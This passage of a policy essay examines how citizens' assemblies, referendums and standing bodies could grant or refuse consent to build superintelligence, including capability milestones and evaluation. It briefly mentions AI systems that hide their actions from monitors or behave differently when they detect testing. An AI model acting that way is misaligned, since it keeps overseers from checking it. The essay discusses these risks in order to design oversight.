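Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for handing a decision to a democratic process is stronger when the decision affects third parties, when they cannot easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the cost of the process. The decision to build superintelligence meets all three conditions, since a company that built it would expose people to the danger whether or not they used its products. But Ovadya and colleagues do not conclude that such decisions must be binding, and they warn that a badly designed process could bind an authority to a poor decision.

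Making the verdict binding could also improve the deliberation. If citizens knew that governments had to carry out their decision, a wider range of people might accept the invitation, and participants would have less reason to limit their recommendations to what they thought politicians would accept.

The main objection to a binding verdict is that nobody could hold the assembly's members responsible for it. If an elected government permitted superintelligence against a panel's advice, voters could punish it at the next election, unless superintelligence had killed them by then. After a binding verdict, politicians could blame an assembly that had already disbanded. Politicians who wanted to permit superintelligence but feared the voters might welcome a binding assembly because its 100 members would take the blame.

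A binding assembly would also be a more attractive target for bribery and threats. If it were about to keep the ban by 55 votes to 45, anyone who could turn six members could lift the ban, and a developer or foreign government might pay almost anything to do that. There is little reason to bribe an advisory assembly if the government can ignore it. Organizers could give members police protection and keep their names secret until after the vote, as courts sometimes do for jurors. But secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to check who was serving and easier for an opponent of the verdict to claim that the draw was rigged.

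Binding power is also of little use if the government decides when to convene the assembly. A government that wanted permission could wait until it expected a favourable vote, then treat the result as final. This arrangement would be L3 under the Democracy Levels, because L4 requires the process to start automatically. A law that makes an assembly's decisions binding should therefore also specify when the government must convene one.

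### An assembly that can refuse but not permit

A compromise would give the assembly a veto but not the sole power to give permission. In Ruth's country, the ban would end only if a majority of the assembly voted to lift it and then either the legislature or the voters in a referendum agreed. If the assembly refused, nobody could lift the ban until a new assembly had considered the question.

The assembly would then never have to consent on Ruth's behalf. The final decision to end the ban would be made either by people she can vote out or in a ballot in which she can vote.

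Daniel, who hopes superintelligence will cure him, would have more reason to complain. Even if most voters and every party in parliament wanted to proceed, 51 randomly chosen people could stop them. An unlucky draw is much less likely to block a popular proposal under a simple majority than under a two-thirds rule. Since the proposal must also pass a second vote, the law could reasonably require a simple majority in the assembly and apply the stricter rule only to that second vote.

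A second vote, by parliament or by referendum, protects people only if it might reject what the assembly approved. If the government controls parliament and is determined to proceed, requiring parliament's approval won't reduce the risk of a mistaken permission. A referendum that approved mistaken permissions half the time, independently of the assembly, would halve that risk. In practice the reduction would be smaller, because the same advertising and news would reach both the assembly and the voters.

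A high threshold in parliament would not necessarily ensure broad public support. Mongolia requires a three-quarters vote in parliament to amend its constitution, but the ruling party won more than 80% of the seats in 2016 and 2020 with about 46% of the vote, so it could pass amendments without majority support among voters. A referendum is therefore a better test of "strong public buy-in". The law could make a yes vote by the assembly trigger a referendum automatically so that the government couldn't shelve it, much as British Columbia and Ontario promised to put the proposals of their citizens' assemblies on electoral reform to the voters.

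A veto also changes who would gain from corrupting the assembly. A company that bought a yes vote would still have to win a referendum, while a competitor or foreign government that bought a no vote would block authorization at least until the next assembly. This is a serious weakness if delay would cause many deaths, though a corrupt refusal could be reversed.

The greatest legal weakness is that parliament might abolish the veto. Denmark's parliament closed its Board of Technology with an ordinary statute, and Mongolia's created a new amendment procedure and used it the next day. A government that lost the assembly's vote could repeal the veto and then lift the ban. A country could guard against this by writing the veto into its constitution or requiring a referendum to repeal it. If its constitution made both too difficult, parliament could at least pass a rule that no repeal takes effect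 until after the next election, although a determined majority might repeal that rule too.

A veto over lifting a ban on superintelligence would give an assembly no power if companies were already free to build superintelligence. The legislature would therefore have to enact the ban before giving the assembly the veto.

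## How could the process reach a whole nation, or the world?

Suppose Ruth's country gives its assembly a veto and puts any yes vote to a referendum. The 100 members would spend months hearing evidence about superintelligence, and then 100 million people would vote after seeing some headlines and advertisements. Ireland's voter survey suggests that many of them wouldn't know the assembly had met. Ana lives in a neighbouring country. Superintelligence built in Ruth's country could kill her too, but she would have no chance of a seat in the assembly and no vote in the referendum.

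### Informing the voters

Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a national holiday, Deliberation Day, shortly before an election. The state would pay voters to spend the day at a nearby school or community centre. They would discuss the main issues in small groups, agree on questions for party representatives, hear the answers in a larger meeting, and return to their groups to discuss what they had heard. A government could hold a similar day before a referendum on superintelligence.

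This would answer much of Lafont's objection to blind deference, because voters would hear the arguments for themselves. But they would have only a day, while assembly members get months, and people who stayed at home could still vote. If half the adults in Ruth's country came and sat in groups of 15, they would form more than three million groups, far too many for trained facilitators to run.

Software could do some of the moderating. According to The Loop's *Rethinking global governance with AI and deliberation*, Stanford's Online Deliberation Platform has used AI-assisted moderation to balance participation among hundreds of people, including in Taiwanese forums on AI governance. In 2022, Meta and Stanford held online discussions of cyberbullying among nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries. A Deliberation Day for 50 million people would be more than 7,000 times as large as the 2022 discussions.

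A program that moderates discussions has many more chances to steer them if it answers questions about superintelligence than if it only keeps time and prompts quiet people. A biased human facilitator misleads one table, but a biased program could mislead every table in the country in the same direction, leaving voters with no differently informed group to compare themselves with.

### Collecting opinions with AI

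AI can also carry opinions from the public to the assembly, as it did for the district assembly on climate policy in Seoul. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, argues that such tools can make up for the limited representativeness of small mini-publics.

More contributors don't necessarily make a more representative group, though. Landemore wants to consult the world through chatbots. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), she points out that ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users and that Gemini and Meta AI each have roughly a billion monthly users. She concedes that these people may not represent humanity. Their views on superintelligence would probably differ from everyone else's in a way that matters, since some people avoid chatbots because they dislike AI.

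Suppose a third of the world's adults use chatbots, and 60% of these users would permit superintelligence, but only 30% of non-users would. A consultation of users would then show 60% in favour, when only 40% of all adults were. Consulting a billion users instead of a thousand would not correct this error, because non-users would still be left out.

Landemore replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion instead of voiding the constitutions. This is a reasonable defence of a text that people can amend, but a poor defence of permission to build superintelligence, which might leave no later generation to correct the mistake.

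The summaries could be biased too. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared the apparent values of 25 AI models with survey answers from 88 countries. Some models were more secular or more individualist than any society, and they tended to narrow the world's range of moral views. If a million people objected that humans have no right to create a mind superior to their own, such a model might group the objection with complaints about privacy under "ethical concerns".

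The companies that make the models would also have a stake in the result. Landemore suggests having several models debate one another, leaving a record of their disagreements for outsiders to check. This would help expose a bias that only one company had. But if all the companies wanted permission to build superintelligence, none of their models would be a reliable check on the others.

People could do some of the checking without AI. Researchers with no ties to the companies could read 1,000 comments chosen at random and estimate the share of contributors opposed to superintelligence to within about three percentage points. An AI summary of all the comments would add little to that estimate, but it would be more useful for finding rare arguments the sample missed.

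In Habermolt, a debate system from Singapore, an AI agent learns a user's opinions and argues for them in online deliberations. The Cooperative AI Foundation notes that users can read and correct what their agent wrote. A user who did so carefully might learn a good deal, but one who left it to the agent would be no better prepared for a referendum. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticize simulations that replace people's participation with an algorithm's version of their views. In the same series, Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam warn that online platforms can attract many participants without giving them real influence.

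### Giving foreigners a say

Many political theorists think that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. This principle is hard to apply to most policies, because almost any law affects some foreigners slightly. It is easier to apply to superintelligence if the danger is human extinction, because extinction would affect everyone about as much as anything could.

Ruth's country could reserve some seats in its assembly for foreigners. But it has less than 2% of the world's roughly six billion people over the age of 15. If foreigners had seats in proportion to their numbers, they would fill 98 of the 100, and the assembly would no longer be a national one.

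Other countries could instead hold their own assemblies. The Danish Board of Technology tried something similar with World Wide Views, which it first organized before the United Nations climate summit in Copenhagen. Citizens in dozens of countries met on the same day, read the same information and voted on the same questions. The organizers could compare results across countries, and poorer countries could take part without paying for flights. The summit ended without a binding treaty, so the citizens' views had little chance of shaping an agreement.

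The format would suit a vote on superintelligence in one respect, because each country's verdict would be visible and a large country's couldn't obscure a small one's. But participants in such meetings talk only to people from their own country. An American who thought superintelligence was worth the risk would never have to justify that to someone in India who expected none of the profits.

The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 EU member states took part in a three-month panel on democratic resilience, which included AI among its topics. The essay *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* cites ten completed European panels, with about 2,000 members in all, as a precedent for overseeing AGI. It proposes separate juries on safety, the economy, rights and the global commons, and another to resolve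 conflicts between them. That division would be a mistake for a single question such as whether to permit superintelligence, because the members who understood the economic benefits would not be the ones who had studied the danger.

### A hundred people from 49 countries

The 2021 Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis, founded by civil society groups and researchers, was the first citizens' assembly to draw its members from the whole world. Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023) evaluated it in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, using surveys, observation, transcripts and 48 interviews. Curato had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees, and her university's research centre was a founding partner, but she and her colleagues are frank about what went wrong.

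The organizers used an algorithm to pick 100 points on the map, weighted by population. A local organization near each point, called the "community host", looked for four to six possible members, and the organizers chose one person per point from the resulting pool of 675. The final group closely matched the world's population by age, gender and opinion on whether climate change was a global crisis. China and India had 18 members each and the United States had five. About three quarters of countries had none, including the Pacific island states, which are among the most exposed to climate change. A person over 15 had about a one in 60 million chance of a seat, compared with Ruth's one in a million chance in her own country.

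The lottery selected locations at random, but recruitment within them was less random. The rules required at least two degrees of separation between hosts and members, but some hosts recruited people they knew from work or language classes, or relatives of their friends. They often had little choice. The pandemic had stopped them knocking on doors, and one host in Latin America thought it dangerous to approach strangers in the street. Hosts in authoritarian countries found it difficult to approach random people about a political event online.

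Curato and colleagues are rightly reluctant to condemn hosts in communities where everyone knows everyone. But if such an assembly could authorize superintelligence, the hosts would be obvious targets for anyone who wanted to rig the vote. A company or government that controlled one host could choose all the candidates for that seat, and the final lottery would make no difference.

Members met online for 68 hours over 11 weeks. Many treated the assembly as a class, with the facilitators as teachers. The experts recorded their testimony in advance, so members had little chance to question them. Some members relied on translators of uneven quality or lost their internet connection. Curato and colleagues doubt that better design could remove all of these inequalities.

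About a third of the members had told recruiters that climate change was not a global crisis. Yet the evaluators found no climate denial in the discussions they studied, and little doubt about how urgent the problem was. These members may have changed their minds, never denied climate change outright, or felt unable to contradict the teacher. The discussions also lacked deep criticism of capitalism, perhaps because the advisory committee on evidence had prioritized action possible within five years. A world assembly on superintelligence could have the right number of sceptics and still vote without hearing much from them.

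Members of the Global Assembly read their declaration at the COP26 climate summit in Glasgow on 1 November 2021, according to *Global Assembly demands climate action* (2021). Curato and colleagues conclude that the assembly became a potential player in climate politics but struggled to influence negotiations and policies. Governments had not asked for its advice or promised to do anything with it.

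### A permanent assembly and the United Nations

The organizers' successor project, a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly, has better connections. Tech Policy Press' *Could a global citizens assembly rebalance the nationalist AI arms race* reports that it began in New York in September 2024 with the backing of Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others. Its 2026 assembly, on food and climate, slightly overrepresented regions threatened by climate change, according to *Climate and food from a global perspective*. The assembly produced 22 "calls to action", according to the organization's *Global assemblies*.

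| | Global Assembly, 2021 | Global Assembly on Food and Climate, 2026 | European panel on democratic resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 100 | 105 | About 150 |
| Countries | 49 | More than 60 | 27 |
| Time | 68 hours over 11 weeks | 42 hours over 8 weeks | Three sessions over three months |
| Intended audience | Governments at COP26 | Governments and climate summits | European Commission |
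| Result | A declaration | 22 calls to action | 23 recommendations |

Brazil, which chaired the COP30 climate summit, planned to invite the permanent assembly to report back at the next summit, according to the event page *People in the Lead*. That would be more than the 2021 assembly had, but it would only allow the permanent assembly to speak. The European panel has the clearest audience because the Commission convened it and can propose laws, a power no institution has for the whole world.

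For AI, the closest equivalent is the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that every government has an equal seat. More than 1,500 organizations and individuals sent written comments beforehand. Governments prioritized capacity-building, while most other groups put safety first. People who write to the United Nations about AI are not a random sample of citizens, so this difference may not show that governments neglect what their citizens care about most.

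The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to give ordinary people a regular place in this process, published a white paper on the day the Dialogue opened. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) summarizes the plan as global engagement from above, community assemblies from below, and a "docking point" to connect the two. The campaign's backers had already considered several formats in a 2024 options paper, described in The Living Library's *Global citizen deliberation on artificial intelligence*, including an independent global assembly on AI, a series of local dialogues, and citizens' reviews of AI summits and scientific reports.

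The campaign is still young. In May, the organizers were drafting partnership agreements and looking for money, according to Connected by Data's *Citizens' Track on AI Update* (2026). They held a session at the Palais des Nations in July, and by September the Citizens' Track on AI was running workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. New co-chairs are now preparing the second Dialogue, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), so the campaign could still get a formal role.

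Even if the Dialogue had a formal channel for citizens to advise the governments taking part, it couldn't authorize anything. It exists to facilitate discussion and has no power to stop a company in California or Hangzhou.

### Landemore's three tiers

Landemore would prefer face-to-face deliberation in as many countries as possible, followed by a global citizens' assembly. She fears there may not be time, so in her August essay she proposes starting with something faster and replacing it in stages.

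In the first tier, AI models would consult people around the world and, within months, draft a short statement of what most of them want AI to do and never do. The results would show regional differences, such as more emphasis on privacy in the West and more interest in development among people in Africa and India. In the second tier, people would deliberate with one another online, with AI facilitating, and correct the first draft. In the third, countries would hold citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. A global assembly would then ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts. Landemore wants AI companies to provide the infrastructure for the early stages and the United Nations to convene the last stage.

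This order makes sense for a set of principles, because a rough draft is better than nothing if time runs out. It would be dangerous for permission to build superintelligence, because companies could act on a favourable first draft before the slower assemblies could overrule it. If the process covered superintelligence, the first two tiers should be able to recommend keeping a ban or suggest conditions, but only the third should be able to recommend lifting it.

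Landemore compares the resulting "global constitution" to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments and campaigners have invoked for decades. She doesn't claim that the constitution would bind anyone in law, and she admits that many governments violate the Declaration daily. In her plan, countries that refused to take part could lose diplomatic credibility, access to joint safety research, and preferential supplies of chips and computing power.

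Those penalties would worry a European government that depends on foreign chips much more than they would worry the United States, whose own companies design many of the best ones. A norm that gains strength over decades may also come too late if somebody builds superintelligence in five years.

### A witness for rivals

A month later, Landemore and Tang proposed a more specific job for a global assembly. They describe two linked races, one between AI companies and one between the United States and China. American companies and officials argue against binding rules by warning that China would win. If the two governments stopped racing, the companies would lose their best excuse for opposing those rules.

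Landemore and Tang think both races resemble the "stag hunt", which game theorists take from a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep their posts, but each could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. They all prefer the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he doubts that the others will stay. The stag stands for a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare for the temporary lead that one country could gain by racing.

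The table gives invented values, from one government's point of view, to show how this works.

| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If the rival slows down with probability p, slowing down is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Slowing down is better if p is greater than two thirds. A government that puts the chance at 50% will race, but it will slow down if somebody it trusts convinces it that the chance is 80%.

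Landemore and Tang want assurance instead of a world government with the power to coerce. They think assurance requires verification and a witness that all sides find credible. Evaluators inside the laboratories could help with verification. A citizens' assembly that reflected humanity's diversity would be the witness.

The argument depends on the table's value of 3 for racing alone. If a government valued that outcome at 5, it would do better to race no matter what its rival did, and no assurance could change its mind. Someone in Washington who expects superintelligence to bring lasting military dominance, and thinks the danger of losing control of it is small, might well value racing alone at 5. Landemore and Tang assume that governments fear a lead that could ruin everyone, including the leader. That may be true, but some officials would have to be persuaded of it before a witness could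 help.

### What would make Washington or Beijing listen?

The American and Chinese governments would look first at who was in the assembly. If it copied the 2021 lottery, China would have 18 members and the United States five. If the other 82 members split evenly, 18 Chinese members voting together would make the result 59 to 41. Washington would ask whether those members were free to disagree with their government. Beijing could object that the assembly worked mainly in English, as the 2021 one did, or used American AI models to translate and summarize. Requiring a majority in every region of the world as well as overall would reduce Washington's worry, but it would also make permission harder to obtain.

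The two governments would also ask how the members could know whether each side was keeping the agreement. A farmer from Uganda may have no wish to see either country win, which makes her a fair judge. But she can't detect a secret training run, so she would rely on inspectors. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let evaluators in, which may reassure Beijing a little about two American companies but gives Washington no information about Chinese ones. An assembly could judge whether a violation that inspectors reported was serious enough to end the agreement, but only if both governments had already admitted the inspectors.

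Neither government has shown much interest in giving the United Nations such a role. The United States sent only working-level officials to the Dialogue in Geneva, where its representative stressed adoption and economic growth (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Less than two weeks later, China opened its own AI conference in Shanghai, with a speech by President Xi Jinping and a meeting on global governance for dozens of countries (Tech Policy Press, *The world must decide how to govern AI*). The two governments can also deal with each other directly. AI was on the agenda for President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, and a second commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) approved of its inclusion.

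Past mini-publics suggest that independence from governments reduces an assembly's influence. The Danish and South Korean panels had the backing of a parliament or a president, whereas the Boston panel and the 2021 Global Assembly were independent and easy to ignore. Landemore and Tang want an assembly free of national governments, but those governments are more likely to heed one they have asked for.

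A treaty could reconcile these aims to some extent. The United States and China could agree to ban superintelligence until a global assembly voted to lift the ban, and promise in advance to accept its decision. They would pay for the assembly jointly, and neither would choose its members. According to the campaign group Democracy Without Borders, Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas once suggested something similar for a single company, with an assembly of people from all over the world joining or replacing the appointed members of OpenAI's board. That would restrain OpenAI but not its competitors, a problem that a treaty between the leading countries would largely avoid.

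Ana would gain a small chance of a seat. Ruth could be worse off, because a world majority might permit superintelligence even though her own country had refused. Her country could block superintelligence on its own territory by requiring its assembly and voters to agree as well, but it couldn't protect her from a system that another country built with the world's permission.

Washington and Beijing might find such a treaty easier to accept than it first appears, because the assembly's answer would apply to both, so a refusal would not let one overtake the other. They would still disagree about timing, since the country in the lead would want an early yes and the country behind would want a long delay in which to catch up. They would find it easiest to agree while neither was sure which was ahead.

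## Could a standing body renew or withdraw consent as AI advances?

If Washington and Beijing can agree on a vote only while neither is sure of its lead, they will have to hold it before anyone can describe the systems that will follow. Ruth's country has the same problem. Suppose its assembly and then its voters agree to lift the ban on superintelligence, and a company takes six years to build it. By then some of the evidence they heard will have turned out to be wrong, and the company may be using methods that no witness mentioned.

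The country could instead give permission in stages. A standing body is a permanent institution whose members rotate by lot. It would let companies advance up to a capability milestone, a measured level of AI ability set in advance by law, and then decide whether they could go further.

### What a single vote leaves open

People who voted for a system that answers scientists' questions haven't obviously agreed to one that runs laboratories and designs its own successor, just as a patient who agrees to have her appendix removed hasn't agreed to whatever else the surgeon decides to do while she is unconscious. A government might be legally right that the ballot covered both systems because both are superintelligence, but the voters would not have known what they were accepting.

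It would also be unclear when a company needed permission. Experts have not agreed on a threshold for superintelligence, so a company could improve its systems a little at a time and claim that each one fell just short. If permission were required at milestones well below superintelligence, the company would have to ask before that dispute arose.

A refusal can go out of date too. If researchers found a reliable way to control advanced AI a year after an assembly had voted no, Daniel would want another vote at once. The Sanders bill, which calls for a permanent ban according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), does not provide for one. A later Congress could repeal the ban, but it wouldn't have to review the evidence again. People who think superintelligence should never exist will see this as an advantage, since companies couldn't wear the public down by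 asking every year.

### Proposals for permanent bodies

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans. Members would study AI for three months and then serve for two years. They would choose three constitutions, which are documents that set out the values an AI model should follow. Companies, non-profits, universities and anyone who had collected 100,000 signatures could submit candidates. Developers would qualify for federal contracts only with models that followed one of the three chosen constitutions.

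The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, would evaluate the resulting models. If advances in AI made a constitution inadequate, CAISI could call the council back and suggest amendments. Otherwise the constitutions would last two years, and the next council could keep, amend or replace them.

A body that authorized superintelligence would need a similar timetable and trigger, but Frazier's council would have no say over whether companies develop anything. A developer could ignore it and give up government contracts. Frazier expects few to do so because the contracts are lucrative, but a company that expected to earn far more from superintelligence might give them up.

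The recommendation for a standing British assembly on AI came from a one-day event in Edinburgh on 26 March 2026. Its 99 participants, who came from government, health care, finance, universities and civil society, were not a random sample. They worked in 13 groups, each of which wrote three policy actions. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Governing the Future* (2026), several groups independently asked for a permanent, well-funded assembly that would include children's views.

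The report on the event doesn't specify the assembly's size, term of service or powers. The university's announcement of the report describes citizens' assemblies in general as making recommendations, so this one would presumably be advisory. A theme of the event was "not whether AI should be developed, but on whose terms", which leaves out whether to develop it at all, the question Ruth most wants answered. The university also recommended itself as the assembly's partner, while asking the government for long-term funding for the supercomputer it hosts. It has expertise in running such bodies, but an assembly that might restrict AI research needs a partner that would lose less from those restrictions.

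In *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, Antoine Vergne proposes parallel juries on different aspects of AGI. He argues that elections are too slow for AI and that randomly selected panels can reconvene very quickly. An open ledger would record every hearing, vote and expert brief, and members could use AI assistants to translate evidence and look for counter-arguments. But his main example, the French climate convention, met for seven long weekends, which is weak evidence that a panel can respond in days. He does not mention any power for the juries to stop development.

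Two proposals for global bodies go further. Project Save the World recommended a global assembly that would prescribe solutions and monitor whether people obeyed the law. Its members would serve for at most two or three years, according to Peace Magazine. One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public* proposes that citizens' assemblies set binding "red lines", which experts would turn into standards and existing governments would enforce. A red line could forbid superintelligence, so this proposal comes closest to a power to stop it.

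| Proposal | Members | Task | Power to stop development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frazier's council | 100, for two years | Choose three constitutions | None |
| Standing British assembly | Unspecified | Give the public a continuing role in AI decisions | None specified |
| Vergne's parallel juries | Unspecified | Oversee safety, the economy, rights and the global commons | None specified |
| Project Save the World's assembly | Unspecified number, for two or three years at most | Prescribe solutions and monitor compliance | None specified |
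| One Project's assembly | Unspecified | Set goals and red lines | Yes, if governments enforce its red lines |

One Project cites a poll in which 66% of Americans supported citizen panels "helping set AI rules". Those supporters may not want a panel that can overrule Congress.

### Choosing the milestones

A law for Ruth's country might set four milestones. Companies would need permission to go beyond a system that can complete month-long AI research projects, because such a system could speed up work on its successor. They would need permission again if a system proved able to hide its actions from the people monitoring it, and again once a system outperformed most specialists in most fields. The last vote would be on superintelligence. Each permission would cover only the stage up to the next milestone, so members would be judging systems not much more capable than those that already existed.

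Frazier argues that laws should aim at outcomes instead of technical features such as a model's size, because those features go out of date. This is a good reason to define milestones by what systems can do. However, developers can't test a system before it exists, though they can report how much computation they plan to use to train it. The law could require them to stop and run tests when training reaches a set amount of computation, with the results determining whether the system has reached a milestone. The computation limits would have to fall over time, since better methods let developers do more with the same amount.

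The tests have weaknesses of their own. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures them by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to an AI system, and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the system's chance of success on a task that takes people time t is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon, the length of task at which the system succeeds half the time, and β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 40 hours and β is 1, the system succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take people 10 hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks that take them about 24 minutes.

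A law that set a milestone at "week-long tasks" would therefore have to specify a success rate, or a developer could choose one that kept its system below the milestone. The right rate depends on what is being measured. A cyberattack that works half the time is already serious, so a milestone for dangerous abilities should use a low rate. Safety measures should have to meet a high rate, because one that works only half the time is too unreliable.

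Tests also have ceilings. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, was once a standard measure of progress, but leading models now score so high that it can barely distinguish between them. The time horizon has the same limitation. If the longest task in the set takes people 20 hours, a system that completes them all might have a horizon of 40 hours or 400, so it could pass a 200-hour milestone without anyone noticing.

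Even below the ceiling, scores can mislead. A system may have seen the questions in training, do much better with different software around it, or behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. The campaign group PauseAI warns that evaluations alone are not enough, and notes that the list of dangerous capabilities may change as AI improves. The standing body should therefore be able to add milestones.

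The law could also treat a milestone as reached whenever the available tests can't rule it out. Developers would then want to pay for harder tests, because otherwise they would have to stop. But evaluators who opposed superintelligence could halt development by failing to produce a test, so the body would need the power to accept other evidence.

### Who would do the measuring?

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scheme in which private organizations certify developers. If developers could choose their own evaluators, they would have reason to choose lenient ones, so a government commission would license the certifiers, investigate them for negligence and revoke their licences if necessary. Developers would then have an incentive to avoid a lax certifier, presumably because its certificates could become worthless.

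This might work for ordinary AI products, but the commission would usually act after a certifier had failed. For superintelligence, the law could stop developers from choosing their own evaluators. It could assign evaluators by lot and pay them from a levy on the whole industry.

The evaluators also shouldn't control when citizens meet. In Frazier's plan, CAISI would compile the members' training materials, analyse the candidate constitutions, track capabilities and decide whether to recall the council. A government could prevent a vote by telling this one agency to find that nothing important had changed. A standing body should be able to call a vote itself, for example at the request of a third of its members.

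### What happens if nobody has voted

Suppose a company reaches a milestone before the standing body has voted, because a strike or a lawsuit over the body's lottery has delayed the vote. If permission continues by default, the company has a motive to cause more delays. If all earlier permission ends, people may lose systems they depend on, such as one that manages a patient's medical treatment. A better default would freeze development at the milestone and leave existing systems in use.

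Permission should also lapse after a fixed time, such as a year, even if no company has reached the next milestone. Researchers might discover in the meantime that a system everyone thought safe was not. The lapse would have the same effect as a freeze until the body renewed the permission.

Chips could enforce such a rule. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses processors whose software enforces rules on their use. If the rules expire without a replacement, the chips revert to a stricter baseline, which could still let people use existing AI systems but block AI research and development. In Ruth's country, the rules would expire on the same day as the permission.

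Under one option in the proposal, several parties would each have to approve new rules. Any of them could then stop the whole industry, which the paper suggests may be desirable for a technology with existential implications. A citizens' body could be one of those parties. But according to the paper, major states would probably reject a rule that could keep them out of frontier research indefinitely. They would be more likely to accept a freeze if they knew when the next vote would be.

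### How fast AI could outgrow a decision

Ireland's assembly began its work on abortion in November 2016, and voters decided the question 18 months later, in May 2018. Suppose AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, doubles every four months. Over 18 months, it would grow about 23-fold (2^(18/4)). AI that could do a day's work at the first session could do about a month's work by the time people voted. In a three-month process, it would progress only from one day's work to less than two.

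| Process | Length | Growth if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short hearing and vote | 3 months | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
| A parliament's year to respond, as in German-speaking Belgium | 12 months | 8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| Irish abortion process | 18 months | 23-fold | 4.8-fold |
| One term on Frazier's council | 24 months | 64-fold | 8-fold |

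The calculation suggests that a faster process could save the most time after the assembly finishes its work. The Irish assembly spent only five months on abortion, during which the length of tasks AI can do would have grown 2.4-fold. It would have grown another 9.5-fold over the next 13 months, while politicians studied the report, drafted the amendment and held the referendum. The trend may not continue, though, and a 23-fold increase in task length doesn't make AI 23 times as dangerous.

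A standing body could shorten the first stage because its members would already know the basics. One Project claims that an assembly can produce policy in weeks, and Korea's reactor panel took about a month from its orientation day to its final vote. The second stage would remain slow if every milestone required a referendum. A country could instead hold referendums only before the first permission and before superintelligence, and let the standing body decide on the milestones in between.

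Speeding up an assembly can weaken its deliberation. Oliver Escobar, who designed the Edinburgh event, described it as "deliberately slowed down, analogue, face-to-face, human-paced" and thought this was essential to real deliberation. If the freeze made companies wait at the milestone, an assembly could take 18 months to consider a system that hadn't changed since the first session. Daniel would lose out from the delay, though, and foreign developers who didn't observe the freeze could advance 23-fold while Ruth's country deliberated.

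The spacing of milestones determines how often members vote. If the doubling time is four months, a milestone at every doubling would mean three votes a year, and a milestone at every tenfold increase would mean a vote about every 13 months. The wider spacing is easier on members but lets each permission cover systems that are much less familiar.

### Expertise without capture

Members who serve for years would understand AI better than newcomers, but companies would have longer to befriend them, offer them jobs or bribe them. Bouricius (2013) argues in *Democracy Through Multi-Body Sortition* that no single body drawn by lot can combine the expertise gained in long service with the protection from outside influence that short terms give. He proposes dividing the work among several bodies, as Athens did. A randomly selected Athenian council of 500 prepared proposals, and from the end of the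 fifth century BC new laws needed the approval of separate panels of 1,001 citizens.

His design is for lawmaking in general. The last column of the table adapts it to AI.

| Body | Bouricius's design | Possible role |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda council | Chooses topics but drafts nothing | Calls a vote at each milestone |
| Interest panels | About a dozen volunteers each, who draft proposals | Suggest conditions for permission |
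| Review panel | Perhaps 150 people, serving about three years | Questions developers and writes the final text |
| Policy jury | At least 400 people, who vote once and go home | Grants or refuses permission |
| Rules council | Sets procedures for the other bodies | Decides how to run the lotteries and hearings |
| Oversight council | Monitors the staff and can probably dismiss them | Hears complaints of biased briefings |

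A company that bribed most of the review panel would still have to persuade a jury it had never met. Jurors would serve for about a week and vote by secret ballot, so anyone who bought a vote couldn't check how the juror had voted. Service would be nominally compulsory, which should reduce the volunteer bias that affects most mini-publics.

But the jury can vote only on what reaches it. A captured review panel could protect a company by never finishing a proposal to withdraw its permission. Under the lapse rule, the company would still lose its permission after a year if the proposal were unfinished. The rule also gives opponents of superintelligence a reason to capture the panel, because they could end the permission just by keeping the panel from acting. The agenda council could guard against both forms of obstruction by sending the jury a simple motion to renew if the review panel missed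 its deadline.

Bouricius wants jurors to hear both sides and then vote without discussion, so that they don't defer to confident speakers or follow an emerging majority. Their votes would be more independent than those of an assembly that had talked for months, so a jury of 400 would be much better evidence of what the public would think after the same week. But Ruth could object that people who haven't discussed a question haven't reached a considered judgment. The jurors would also depend heavily on the two presentations. Under Bouricius's plan, members of the other panels on each side write the arguments, and the oversight council hears complaints. This helps only if those panels include people with Ruth's concerns.

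The size of the jury also matters more when permission must be renewed repeatedly. If 55% of the public favoured renewal every time and members voted independently, a jury of 99 would renew about 84% of the time, so the chance of five renewals in a row would be only 42%. A jury of 401 would renew about 98% of the time, which raises that chance to 89%. With a small jury, a company could lose its permission through an unlucky draw and could fairly complain about it.

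Bouricius's proposal has no record of working in a modern state, and he recommends trying parts of it in cities first.

### Getting used to saying yes

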